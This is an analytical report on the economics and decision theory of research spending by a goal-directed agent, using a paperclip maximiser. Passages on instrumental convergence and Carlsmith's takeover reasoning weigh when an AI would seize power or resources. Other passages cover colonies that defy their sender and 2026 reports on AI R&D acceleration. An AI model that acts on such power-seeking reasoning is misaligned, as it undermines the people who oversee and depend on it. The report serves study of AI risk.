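An agent that judges research projects one at a time ends up spending some share of its resources on research. Growth economists calculate that share directly by treating research as an investment.

### The best share when ideas never run out

Suppose the paperclip maker has L machines and puts a fraction *s* of them on research. Let B be the total research it has done, in machine-years, and suppose the output of each producing machine is proportional to B^k. The exponent k measures how strongly output responds to research. If k is 1, doubling total research doubles each producing machine's output. If k is 1/3, each doubling of output requires eight times as much total research.

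Suppose also that the number of machines grows by a fixed percentage, *n*, every year. In the long run B settles at *s*L/*n*, so with 2% growth the agent's total research is always about 50 times the current year's. Its output is the number of producing machines times what each one makes, which is proportional to

(1 − *s*)L × (*s*L/*n*)^k.

The agent's choice of *s* affects only the part (1 − *s*)*s*^k. Moving a few more machines into research lowers output in proportion to 1/(1 − *s*) and raises it in proportion to k/*s*. The best share is where these are equal:

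*s* = k/(1 + k).

That is 25% for k = 1/3 and 50% for k = 1. The formula is the one for an agent that splits its resources between building and searching for heavy-tailed designs, with k in place of 1/α. Missing the best share by a moderate amount does little harm when k is small:

| Research share | Output as a percentage of the best, k = 1/3 | Output as a percentage of the best, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
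| 5% | 74% | 19% |
| 10% | 88% | 36% |
| 25% | 100% | 75% |
| 50% | 84% | 100% |

This simplifies a model by the economist Charles Jones. In that model, which Jones explains in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, the long-run growth rate is the degree of increasing returns times the growth rate of research effort. Here k is the degree of increasing returns, so with k = 1/3 and 2% more machines a year, each machine's output grows by about 0.7% a year. The model assumes that ideas never run out and that research effort keeps growing.

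*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) estimates how quickly research becomes more difficult in several fields. Its estimate for the whole US economy corresponds to a k of about 1/3. The number of transistors on a computer chip grew by about 35% a year, while research effort on chips grew by about 7%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a k of about 5, which would justify a research share of 83%. But a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't make a factory twice as productive, so the paperclip maker's own k could be far lower.

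### What impatience does to the share

The formula maximises output in the distant future and leaves out what the agent gives up before then, so an agent that discounts the future should do less research.

Suppose its effective horizon is H years. One more machine-year of research raises what every machine can make by a fraction k/B, so doing that research a year earlier gains the agent kL/B machine-years of output. Paying for it a year earlier loses the agent about 1/H of a machine-year, because it values next year's output that much less than this year's. The gain and the loss are equal when B = kLH. As L grows by *n* a year, the agent has to add *n*B of research each year to keep up, and this takes a share of

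*s* = k*n*H.

With 2% growth, the best shares are:

| Effective horizon | k = 1/3 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.3% | 10% |
| 10 years | 6.7% | 20% |
| 20 years | 13% | 40% |
| Longest horizon the formula covers | 25% (at 37.5 years) | 50% (at 25 years) |

Beyond the longest horizon, output grows faster than the agent discounts it, so the discounted total is infinite and the agent can't use it to compare plans.

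If the number of machines never grows, the agent should spend all its resources on research until B reaches kLH, which takes kH years, and none after that. With k = 1/3 and an effective horizon of 100 years, it would do only research for the first 33 years before making any paperclips.

An agent that values every year equally up to some final date should also do its research first. If it has W machine-years in total and spends *w* of them on research before making anything, its output is proportional to *w*^k × (W − *w*). The best *w* is k/(1 + k) of W, the same fraction as before. With a fixed number of machines and k = 1/3, this agent makes a third more paperclips than one that keeps a quarter of its machines on research throughout its life, because all of its production uses the results of all of its research.

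A real agent would probably spread its research out more than this, because some experiments take years no matter how many machines are available, and some problems appear only in production.

### When research gets harder

Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity as the growth rate that research achieves divided by the number of researchers. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth had slowed somewhat, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

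In the model, the best long-run share of resources to spend on research stays at 25% even though research productivity falls forever. Each 1% improvement takes more research than the last, but it also applies to more machines, and the two effects cancel out.

The cancellation depends on growth. A country can raise its research effort by moving more people into research, but Jones (2002) points out that the fraction of the workforce in research must eventually level off. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones finds that US growth has exceeded its long-run rate for more than 50 years. The extra growth came from better education, a better match between people and jobs, and a rising share of the world's resources going to research. None of these trends can continue forever, and Jones concludes that growth at the technological frontier could slow markedly.

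An agent that builds its own machines doesn't have to wait for a human population to grow, but it too will run out of room. Growth of 2% a year for 10,000 years would multiply its machines by about 10^86, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If its resources grow only with the cube of time, their growth rate in year *t* is 3/*t*, and the formula for a discounting agent gives a research share that shrinks towards zero. With k = 1/3 and an effective horizon of 100 years, the share is 10% in year 1,000 and 1% in year 10,000, even though the agent still has ideas to find.

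### What AI has done to the cost of research

Research productivity may not keep falling if machines can do the research. The evidence from 2026 that they can is strong for some parts of research and mixed for research as a whole.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments. It used eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carried out the experiments within a budget of 40 hours on one processor. At least two human experts attempted each task in the same way, and the best human attempt was the standard.

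Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the computing to reach the same score. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, including salary. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The final scores, however, doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration, so the newest models reach a good result much sooner, but their final results aren't correspondingly better. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI-designed solutions by originality. None contained a component missing from the published literature. The human experts' solutions didn't either, and about nine in ten of them tuned or combined existing methods.

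These tasks were unusually easy to check. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The tasks also left out the choice of which problem to work on, which may be where a far-sighted agent has the most to gain.

In mathematics, where research needs no laboratory, the change has been much larger. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as solved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. In October, OpenAI released 372 results after giving a model about 4,000 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that the computing for each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

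In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of those 372 results. He expects some practical value once people understand the new ideas, because progress in mathematics eventually leads to progress in science and technology.

Reports from the AI companies conflict on how much AI speeds up research as a whole. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind. AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The following month, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for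 faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The research organisation METR studied Anthropic in October 2026 and found a clear acceleration in AI R&D. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the finding as progress at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from increasing. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

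Savings can be large on some tasks but small overall. If AI does half the work of a research programme at a tenth of the former cost, and the other half costs as much as before, the total cost falls only to 55% of what it was. Doubling research productivity across the whole economy would be a much bigger change, but it would offset only 13 years of the decline that Bloom and colleagues measured.

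The best research share can stay the same when research becomes more efficient. If every experiment takes a tenth of the machine time, the agent gets ten times as much research from the same machines, and with k = 1/3 its output eventually rises by a factor of about 2.2. Output rises by that factor at any research share, so the best long-run share is still 25%.

For an agent that discounts, the best share rises if research keeps getting more efficient. For the agent with k = 1/3, 2% growth and an effective horizon of 10 years, it rises from 6.7% to 20% if research becomes 10% more efficient every year. The total amount of research worth having then grows by about 12% a year instead of 2%, so the agent has more to catch up on each year.

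### Ten million years for one percentage point

The stakes are largest for an agent whose goal extends to everything it could ever reach in space. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) estimates what such an agent loses by waiting. The paper is about utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, but much of its arithmetic also applies to an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible.

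The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10^13 stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, each second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers built around the stars simulated people instead, each second of delay would lose about 10^29 lives.

Bostrom argues for putting safety first, even though these numbers seem to be a reason to develop technology as fast as possible. Any delay we could cause would last years or decades, which is short compared with the billions of years that galaxies last. He concludes that lowering the risk of never settling the stars by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

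We can check this by supposing that the future lasts T years and that each year is worth the same. A delay of D years loses D/T of the total value, and a percentage point of risk reduction gains 1% of it, so the two are equal when D is 1% of T. If T is a billion years, the low end of Bostrom's "billions", that delay is 10 million years, so his figure holds. If the chance of success is only 50%, the agent could accept a delay of 20 million years, because a delay loses nothing in the cases where the agent would have failed anyway.

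A year's delay therefore loses about one part in a billion. By the same reasoning, a discovery that permanently raised output by 1% would be worth a wait of 10 million years, if the agent had to make the discovery before setting out.

The delay worth accepting for a given reduction in risk is very sensitive to discounting, although Bostrom says that some discounting would not change his view that delay is an enormous loss. With an effective horizon of 100 years, reducing risk by one percentage point justifies waiting only about one year. The same reduction justifies waiting 10 million years only if the effective horizon is a billion years.

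The goal also has to cover everyone or everything that might exist in that future. Bostrom considers a utilitarian who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. If some people alive today have a real chance of living to see the stars settled, that utilitarian has to weigh safety against speed, since people who die of old age during the wait will miss the benefit.

### How long to wait before setting out

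The following calculation extends Bostrom's arithmetic to estimate how long an agent should spend on research alone before it begins to expand. It is an original illustration, not a published result.

Suppose the agent would achieve the best possible future if it set out with perfect knowledge. Let the shortfall be the fraction of that future it would lose by setting out with only what it knows after *t* years of research. This loss could come from worse designs or from a higher risk of failing completely. Waiting *t* years loses another *t*/T of that future, where T is 1 billion years. The agent should keep waiting as long as another year of research reduces the shortfall by more than one billionth of the best possible future.

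If the shortfall decays as e^(−*t*/100), it halves about every 69 years. The yearly reduction is then e^(−*t*/100)/100, and it reaches one part in a billion when

*t* = 100 × ln(10,000,000) ≈ 1,600 years.

If the shortfall falls as 1/*t*, the yearly reduction is about 1/*t*², and the agent should wait for √1,000,000,000, or about 32,000 years. A still slower decline makes the wait longer:

| Shortfall after *t* years | Best wait | Shortfall that remains | Loss from the wait itself |
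|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−*t*/100) | 1,600 years | 0.00001% | 0.00016% |
| 1/*t* | 32,000 years | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| 1/√*t* | 630,000 years | 0.13% | 0.06% |

The first two waits are long by human standards, since writing is only a little over 5,000 years old. But even 630,000 years is less than a thousandth of the agent's horizon.

A year's delay might lose more than one part in a billion, because stars burn fuel while the agent waits and the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. If the loss were ten times as large, the best wait would fall from 1,600 to about 1,400 years in the first case and from 32,000 to 10,000 in the second. Danger at home matters more. If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a disaster would destroy the agent before it left, the best wait would fall to about 460 years in the first case and 100 in the second.

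All these waits are far shorter than the optimal research period in the growth model. With k = 1/3 and a fixed number of machines, an agent that values each of the next billion years equally should do nothing but research for the first 250 million. The growth model has no best possible technology, so more research can always double each machine's output again, whereas the shortfall can never fall below zero. If physics instead limited each machine's output to 100 times its level after the first year of research, the agent would reach that limit after a million years, or 0.1% of its horizon, and have no reason to continue.

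### Research on the way

The calculation assumes that the agent has to choose between research and expansion, but the agent can do both. Once it controls a billion planets, devoting one of them entirely to research takes only a billionth of its resources. Delaying expansion to do research makes sense only if the agent needs the knowledge before it leaves.

The agent can send later discoveries by radio, which travels at the speed of light and so overtakes any spacecraft. A spacecraft flying at half the speed of light takes 200 years to reach a star 100 light-years away, so a discovery made at home in the first 100 of those years can arrive before it does. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, an agent that sends a spacecraft at 99% of the speed of light to a galaxy a billion light-years away has about 10 million years after the launch to finish its research, which is far longer than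 any wait in the table.

The spacecraft must be able to receive the new designs and build them, and the agent must settle some things before launch, including the spacecraft's speed. If 50 more years of research would let the agent fly at 90% of the speed of light instead of 50%, a spacecraft that left after those 50 years would reach the nearer star after 161 years in all, overtaking the one that left at once. The agent must also fix anything that would stop the spacecraft from accepting corrections. A badly copied goal could lead a distant colony to ignore its instructions, or to use its resources against the agent that sent it.

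So the agent has a strong reason to learn, before it leaves, how to make reliable copies of itself, and a much weaker reason to perfect its paperclip machines. Bostrom's comparison of risk with delay applies best to research on copying, because a permanent failure at the start could affect the entire future.

### When there is little left to find

Technological maturity is the state in which an agent has found nearly every useful technology that physics allows. As the agent nears this state, further research adds less and less to its output. In the growth model, k falls towards zero, and so does the best research share, k/(1 + k).

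Nobody knows how long it would take to get there. An agent that put all its resources into research for 10,000 years and none afterwards would have spent 0.001% of a billion-year future on research. The research share could therefore be close to 100% for longer than human civilisation has existed and still be negligible over the agent's whole life.

Some learning would continue after technological maturity. Each new star system has its own planets and ores, which the agent would have to survey before building anything. As with factories that each need their own test, a larger empire would need more surveys but not more thorough ones. There would also always be new theorems to prove, but a paperclip maker would by then have little use for them.

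## Which goals call for little knowledge?

An agent that always wants more paperclips can keep using new technology until it has found all that physics allows. Many other goals call for less knowledge. Bostrom introduces instrumental convergence with the phrase "almost any final goal", but he formally states only that certain means would help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, which could still exclude a great many goals.

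### Goals that seem exempt

Some goals can be achieved too quickly for much learning to be useful. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Developing advanced technology would only delay the milk. If the trip takes 20 minutes, nothing that takes longer than that to learn is worth learning. The agent should still spend ten seconds checking that the shop is open if there is a 5% chance that it is closed and a wasted trip would lose 40 minutes, because the check saves two minutes on average.

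In a 2025 essay on what would lead AI systems to seek power, Carlsmith describes a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task. Hacking into extra computers might help it, but it may not have time. He adds that the horizon such a system needs depends on how quickly it can gain and use power. How much it can learn in ten minutes also depends on how fast it thinks. A mind a million times faster than a person's could fit in 19 years of thought, but its experiments would still be limited to what can be run in ten minutes.

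A local goal limits the stakes instead. An agent that cares about only one garden might look a thousand years ahead, but a discovery that raises yields by 1% is worth only 1% of that garden's yield to it. The agent gives no weight to the billion other gardens where the discovery would also work.

An agent with a satiable goal has less at stake as it gets richer. Suppose its satisfaction is *x*/(*x* + 1), where *x* is how much it has and one unit is enough to half satisfy it. At *x* = 1, a discovery that doubles *x* raises its satisfaction from 50% to 67%. At *x* = 99, the same discovery raises it from 99% to 99.5%, and at *x* = 1 million, the gain is about half a millionth of full satisfaction. For the paperclip maker, the same discovery is worth more the more factories it has.

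A satiable goal also makes an agent averse to gambles, and research is often a gamble. Suppose an agent has 100 units of what it wants, and a project would use up 10 of them for a 10% chance of bringing in 1,000 more. An agent that always wants more expects to end up with 190 and should go ahead. An agent that needs exactly 100 would fall short nine times out of ten and gain nothing the tenth time. The second agent might still benefit from learning how to protect what it has, for instance by finding out whether its warehouse is likely to flood.

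Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, suggests reducing the danger from AI by building systems whose demands for resources people could easily meet. He focuses on whether such a system would do better by cooperating or attacking. Once people had met its demands, the system would also have less reason to do research.

An agent can achieve other goals with means it already has, so further learning has no marginal value, however much it cares about the result. Bostrom's agent that counts the grains of sand on Boracay could manage with a bucket and a notebook. If it doesn't mind how long the count takes, and nothing will interrupt it, it gains nothing from a faster method. If a typhoon might wash the beach away first, speed matters, and so do better machines.

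An agent may also care about how it acts rather than what results. A climber who wants to reach a summit on foot has no use for a helicopter, and an agent that wants never to tell a lie can succeed by keeping quiet. Most discoveries change what an agent can bring about, so they have little marginal value for an agent that only wants to follow a rule. But few agents are likely to care only about following a rule. An agent that never lies but also slightly prefers a world with fewer diseases has a reason to study medicine, which its rule allows.

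The clearest exceptions are goals opposed to knowledge itself. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI that aims to be as unintelligent as possible, and Bostrom says that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long. Information has negative value for such an agent, and higher stakes make that value more negative. Bostrom also allows for final goals that involve not knowing particular facts. Someone who wants to watch a recorded football match without hearing the score has such a goal, but still needs some knowledge to achieve it, such as which friends are likely to text the result.

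### Thirty-two paperclips and one planet

Bostrom thinks some of these limits are weaker than they look. Once his agent that wants just 32 paperclips has made them, it could use extra resources to check the count, check that each paperclip meets the specification, and correct any mistakes. It could then run more batches of tests. Each would bring much less benefit than the last, but as long as no other action had higher expected utility, the agent would keep testing and acquiring resources for more tests.

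His superintelligence that cares only about its home planet would also keep turning distant matter into computers and defences for that planet, even with steeply declining returns.

Both arguments depend on the extra effort costing the agent almost nothing. To see how much depends on "almost", suppose there is a 10% chance that the 32 paperclips contain a fault, and that each check finds and repairs half of the faults that earlier checks missed. After *n* checks, the chance of a remaining fault is 0.1/2ⁿ. If success is worth S and each check costs *c*, the *n*th check adds 0.1S/2ⁿ, and the agent should stop when the next check would add less than *c*. The number of checks is then about

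*n* = log₂(0.1S/*c*), rounded down.

| Value of success divided by cost of a check (S/*c*) | Checks worth making | Chance of a remaining fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6 | 1 in 640 |
| 1 million | 16 | 1 in 655,000 |
| 1 billion | 26 | 1 in 671 million |
| 1 trillion | 36 | 1 in 687 billion |

The number of checks grows logarithmically, as the number of tests did for two factory designs. Dividing *c* by a thousand adds only ten checks, and the number becomes infinite only if *c* is exactly zero.

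*c* is above zero even for an agent that wants nothing but 32 paperclips and doesn't care about money, electricity or its own time, because handling a paperclip might bend it, and there might be no wire left to make another. If each check has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the set for good, then *c* is a millionth of S, and the agent should make 16 checks. That number doesn't depend on how strongly it wants the paperclips, because S scales both the benefit of a check and the expected loss from it. Any second goal, such as a slight preference for saving electricity, would also give the agent a reason to stop.

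The assumption that every check halves the doubt could also fail. If the agent's ruler is wrong, measuring the same paperclips a hundred times won't reveal it. The agent would need a second ruler, then perhaps a better theory of measurement, so a very modest goal could lead to real research. But all this checking and research can never be worth more than 0.1S, because the agent was already 90% likely to have succeeded. If checking used up nothing the agent valued, it could fill a galaxy with inspection equipment and still learn little beyond the fact that it had probably made 32 paperclips.

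The home-planet argument also implies that a local goal could lead an agent to put a larger share of its resources into research than an unlimited goal would, even though there is much less for the research to improve. A paperclip maker that reached a distant galaxy would turn most of it into paperclips, while an agent that cares only about its home planet would have no use for that galaxy except computation and defense.

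A small danger at home could still stop the expansion, because the distant machines might malfunction and attack the planet they were built to protect. If the next doubling of the computers would improve the planet by one part in a billion but add a one-in-a-million chance of destroying it, the agent should leave the remaining matter alone. An answer from a computer a million light-years away also takes at least a million years to arrive, so only an agent with a very long horizon would build one there.

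Carlsmith finds a similar pattern with power. If an AI system could take over the world very easily and in many ways, even a slight benefit might be enough to make it do so. If takeover is difficult, the decision depends on how the whole plan compares with the best alternative. His example is an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company, with an even chance of getting away with it. Her decision depends on how content she is with her present life and how much she wants the money, which Carlsmith calls her ambition. It also depends on how much she objects to lying and stealing, and how badly she wants to avoid getting caught.

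The last two considerations usually matter less for research than for theft, and a failed experiment usually loses only the resources it used. Whether the agent does research then depends mainly on how well it can already achieve its goal and how much more it wants. An agent with little ambition, in Carlsmith's sense, may do no research even when nothing forbids it, because its known methods are good enough.

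### Proofs about agents with unknown goals

Several authors have tried to prove what an agent would do when nothing is known about its final goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the universe into regions and give their agent a goal that adds up how good things are in each one. The agent may be indifferent to one region but can still take resources from it to use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it ties up some resources for a while, loses none of them and gains new ones. An example is building solar panels that produce more energy than it takes to build them.

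If an agent could use resources from a region it doesn't care about to do better elsewhere than it ever could without them, then every best strategy provably takes something from that region. If the agent does care a little about the region, the result still holds as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than anything it could lose in the region.

In their toy example, each region is a row of ones and zeros, and the agent wants ones in every region except one, which it doesn't care about. It can burn a digit to get energy and use the energy to change a zero into a one. As long as there are enough zeros to change in the other regions, the agent burns every digit in the region it doesn't care about, or all but one. This result depends on the agent not having satisfied its goal yet, because burning digits would gain it nothing if the other regions already contained only ones.

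These theorems support Bostrom's home-planet argument about matter and energy. They provide much less support for his argument about learning, because the agent simply takes the best strategy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this more or less assumes omniscience. Technology can enter their model as a resource that makes new actions possible, but the agent has nothing to discover. Only the final state of the universe counts towards its goal, so a slow plan is as good as a fast one. The model therefore leaves out the delay that makes research unattractive for the agent fetching milk. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that future models of agents with limited computing power might show a reason to seek information.

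Gallow asks instead what an agent would choose if its desires were random. He assumes that every possible history of the world is equally desirable on average, and that each is as likely to be better than that average by any given amount as to be worse by the same amount. He also assumes that how much the agent wants one history is independent of how much it wants any other. He then proves that, for any two plans, the agent is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second.

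From this Gallow concludes that we should not think it more likely than not that an agent with random desires would choose to improve its own mind or to develop technology. But he finds that such an agent tends to keep its present desires, leave less to chance and keep more choices open. The tendency to leave less to chance may even count against improving its mind, since the agent can't foresee what it would choose once it was cleverer. Like Thorstad, he separates what would be useful from what is worth pursuing.

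When Gallow posted a draft on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, a commenter objected that none of his models contained actions like improving one's mind or inventing technology. The commenter proposed a world described by 1,000 numbers that the agent could adjust over a million steps. The agent could use the early steps to improve its intelligence, technology and resources, and so gain finer control over the later ones. The commenter thought it clear that the vast majority of random goals would favour this.

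Gallow replied that he had proved results about every decision, not about particular models. He thought that in the commenter's world, more plans begin by gaining control, but those plans leave more to chance. He had no idea which of these opposing tendencies would be stronger.

We worked out a much smaller case for this report, so it is not a published result. Suppose an agent must choose between two actions when the world is in one of two equally likely states, and a free test would reveal which. How much the agent desires each combination of state, action and whether it ran the test is drawn separately from the same bell curve. The agent runs the test about 58% of the time. With ten equally likely states and ten actions, it runs the test more than 99.9% of the time.

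Gallow's theorem holds in both cases because any single plan that includes the test is equally likely to be better or worse than any single plan without it. But the agent can choose among all the plans. With two states and two actions, four plans include the test and two don't. With ten states and ten actions, ten billion plans include it and only ten don't. The agent can therefore have a very strong tendency to learn even though the odds between any two such plans are even, which fits Gallow's finding that random agents like to keep more choices open.

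An agent with many options still tends to run the test if we impose a modest penalty, meaning a fixed amount subtracted from the desirability of every history in which it runs the test. In the case with two actions, a penalty of a fifth of a standard deviation is enough to make the agent more likely to skip the test than run it. In the case with ten, the penalty has to exceed one standard deviation. Gallow might object to assuming any particular penalty, since its size depends on what the agent wants, which nobody knows. That objection applies equally to anyone who assumes that a superintelligence will lose little by learning.

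The 58% figure is low partly because the agent may like or dislike testing as strongly as it does any result. An agent that cares only about which action it takes in which state never prefers to skip the free test. Half the time it strictly prefers to run the test, and the other half the test makes no difference because the same action is best in both states.

Tarsney uses goals of this kind, which depend only on final outcomes. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of probabilities for those outcomes, and proves that an agent with a random goal will favour more power in several precise senses. Free information fits the same framework, because an agent can always ignore it. So seeking it is a convergent instrumental goal at least in a weak sense, meaning that an agent with a random goal is at least as likely to seek free information as to decline it.

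Tarsney also proves that this kind of prediction has limits. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can make any single outcome three times as likely as each of the others, which gives that outcome a 25% chance.

An easy-to-please agent, which finds nine of the outcomes perfect and one worthless, is certain of a perfect outcome in the first position and has about a 92% chance of one in the second. A hard-to-please agent, which values only one outcome, has an 11% chance of getting it in the first position and a 25% chance in the second. Because the two agents prefer different positions, predicting the choice requires knowing something about which kind of agent is making it.

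The knowledge that is most useful to an agent also depends on its goal. An agent that is easy to please, because only one outcome is bad for it, gains most from learning how to avoid that outcome. If only one outcome is good for it, the agent is hard to please and gains most from learning how to reach that outcome. Only the hard-to-please agent has much reason to keep looking for a better technology when the present one is safe.

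Tarsney's agents become more predictable when they have a prospect of near-absolute power, which is the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Almost any agent with a goal would want that power, unless its prospects were already excellent or it would have to sacrifice a lot in the attempt. It should also want knowledge that would lead to such power. But an agent that already had absolute power would by definition gain nothing from learning how to do more. Tarsney's result therefore helps explain why an agent would do research to gain power, but doesn't imply that it would continue the research afterwards.

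### What counts as most goals?

The results differ partly because they rest on different ways of choosing a goal at random. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what it might ultimately want, but it doesn't imply that every pairing of intelligence and goal is equally common.

"Most goals" is hard to interpret because there are infinitely many possible goals. Gallow proves that whenever two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second, so we can't find the larger group by counting. The same problem arises with whole numbers. In the usual order, half of them are even. If we instead list two odd numbers before each even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on), each number still appears exactly once, but only a third of the numbers along the list are even.

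Suppose every agent wants to make an exact number of paperclips, of at most 50 digits. If every number is equally likely, practically all the agents want far more than a trillion paperclips, and many would need to leave Earth to get enough steel. If instead every length from 1 to 50 digits is equally likely, 24% of the agents want fewer than a trillion. At a gram each, a trillion paperclips take a million tonnes of steel, less than the world's mills produce in a day, so nearly a quarter of these agents could use known technology. Both methods spread the chances evenly, the first over numbers and the second over lengths.

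Gallow expects objections to the choice of probabilities in his own argument as well, and he asks critics to say which distribution over desires they would use instead. For machines, one answer is the distribution of goals that people's methods of building them actually produce. Finding that distribution requires evidence about designers and training, which a theorem about all possible goals can't supply.

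Carlsmith thinks many tasks people want AI systems to do have fairly short horizons, and he sees no strong commercial case for systems that plan over an unlimited future. Some useful tasks do take years, such as helping a company grow or managing someone's retirement savings.

A system's designers may also fail to give it the limited goal they intend. An agent that learns a goal from small tasks might apply it on a much larger scale, just as some people try to influence events centuries away even though evolution never selected their ancestors for doing so. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that learns to be harmless and interprets this as minimising harm even in the distant future. Its horizon would be unlimited, even if its designers had only its next few conversations in mind.

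## When do rivals and dangers make learning worth less, or more?

So far the paperclip maker has had no rivals, and its failed experiments have usually wasted only time and materials. Bostrom admits that his argument is harder to apply to an agent that may face powerful competitors. Strategic considerations then complicate its reasons for seeking knowledge and resources "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend".

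### Knowledge that goes out of date

Strategic knowledge is knowledge of what other agents can do, what they want and what they will do. Unlike the melting point of steel, a rival's plans may change after an agent learns them, because the rival has a reason to change them once it notices that someone is acting on that knowledge.

Suppose the paperclip maker produces 100 units a year and has two roads to its factory. It can find out which road floods in winter, or which one a raider watches. Either study uses 20 units, and either answer saves 10 units a year while it remains true. The drainage never changes, but the raider changes its habits every five years. Over ten years, studying the drainage once takes 2% of the agent's output, and studying the raider twice takes 4%. Over a thousand years, studying the drainage takes 0.02%, while studying the raider every five years still takes 4%. However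 long the agent's horizon, each study of the raider is worth at most 50 units, but the agent has a reason to keep doing new ones.

Prediction can fail altogether when both sides try to predict each other. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, consider a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. The prize might be an ice cream or a bag of chips, depending on the choices, and neither player knows how much the other likes each prize.

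If the first player predicts tails, it plays tails. But a second player that predicts well would foresee this and play heads, making the first player's prediction wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one chooses at random, and a rational player does that only when heads and tails look exactly equally good to it. If the players' tastes can take any value in a continuous range, such a tie has zero probability. Foster and Young prove that in some games of this kind, some player never learns to predict its opponent, however the players learn and however far ahead they look.

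An outside observer might still find regularities in the players' average behaviour. More hopefully, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs players who begin by giving at least a little probability to one another's true strategies. In repeated games whose rules they know, these players eventually reach a point where none could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy.

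A rival can also make some strategic knowledge worthless. If the raider chooses a road each morning by tossing a coin, it has no habit for the paperclip maker to discover, although the paperclip maker might still want to know how many trucks the raider has.

### When knowing more hurts

The theorem that free information never lowers the expected result assumes that learning it doesn't change how anyone else behaves. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* discusses a game by the economist Martin Osborne in which this assumption fails.

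We can illustrate this with a deal between the paperclip maker and a steel mill. The mill can trust the paperclip maker or be cautious. The paperclip maker can deal fairly or try one of two loopholes in the contract. Only one loophole works, and at first both are equally likely to be the working one. The table lists the paperclip maker's result first and the mill's second.

| Paperclip maker's choice | Mill trusts | Mill is cautious |
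|---|---|---|
| Deal fairly | 2, 2 | 0.5, 1 |
| Use the loophole that works | 3, 0 | 0.75, 1 |
| Use the loophole that fails | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

If the paperclip maker doesn't know which loophole works, guessing gets it 1.5 on average from a trusting mill and 0.375 from a cautious one. Fair dealing is better in both cases. The mill can work this out, so it trusts the paperclip maker, and both get 2.

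If the paperclip maker learns which loophole works, using it is better than dealing fairly, whatever the mill does. A mill that knows the paperclip maker has learned this will be cautious, so the paperclip maker will get only 0.75. If it could learn which loophole works without the mill suspecting, it would get 3.

The harm comes from what the mill knows about the paperclip maker's knowledge. Bostrom therefore says that the usual result, that information never has negative value, assumes agents aren't transparent to one another. But transparency can also help. If the answer is free and the mill can't check whether the paperclip maker has looked, the mill should assume it has. An agent therefore gets 2 if it can prove its ignorance and 0.75 if it can't.

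A transparent agent might not need to stay ignorant. Bostrom suggests that an agent could make keeping its commitments a final goal and let others verify the change. A paperclip maker that had done this could learn all about the loopholes and still be trusted.

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argues that examples like this compare two different games. He proves that when one player's information improves and nobody else's changes, that player can't be worse off in equilibrium. In Osborne's game, for example, secret knowledge raises the paperclip maker's result from 2 to 3. In practice, though, an agent often can't learn something important without others finding out or guessing.

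People seem to understand that turning down information can make others more cooperative. Experimental subjects recognised this in *Strategic commitment to forgo information* (Kandel, Mugerman and Winter, 2025). They played in pairs, and each player could choose whether to learn, for free, which of two games they were about to play. Each found out the other's choice before the game began.

Knowledge can also expose its owner to threats. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) gives the example of blackmail, which can't work until the victim knows that the blackmailer has something to reveal.

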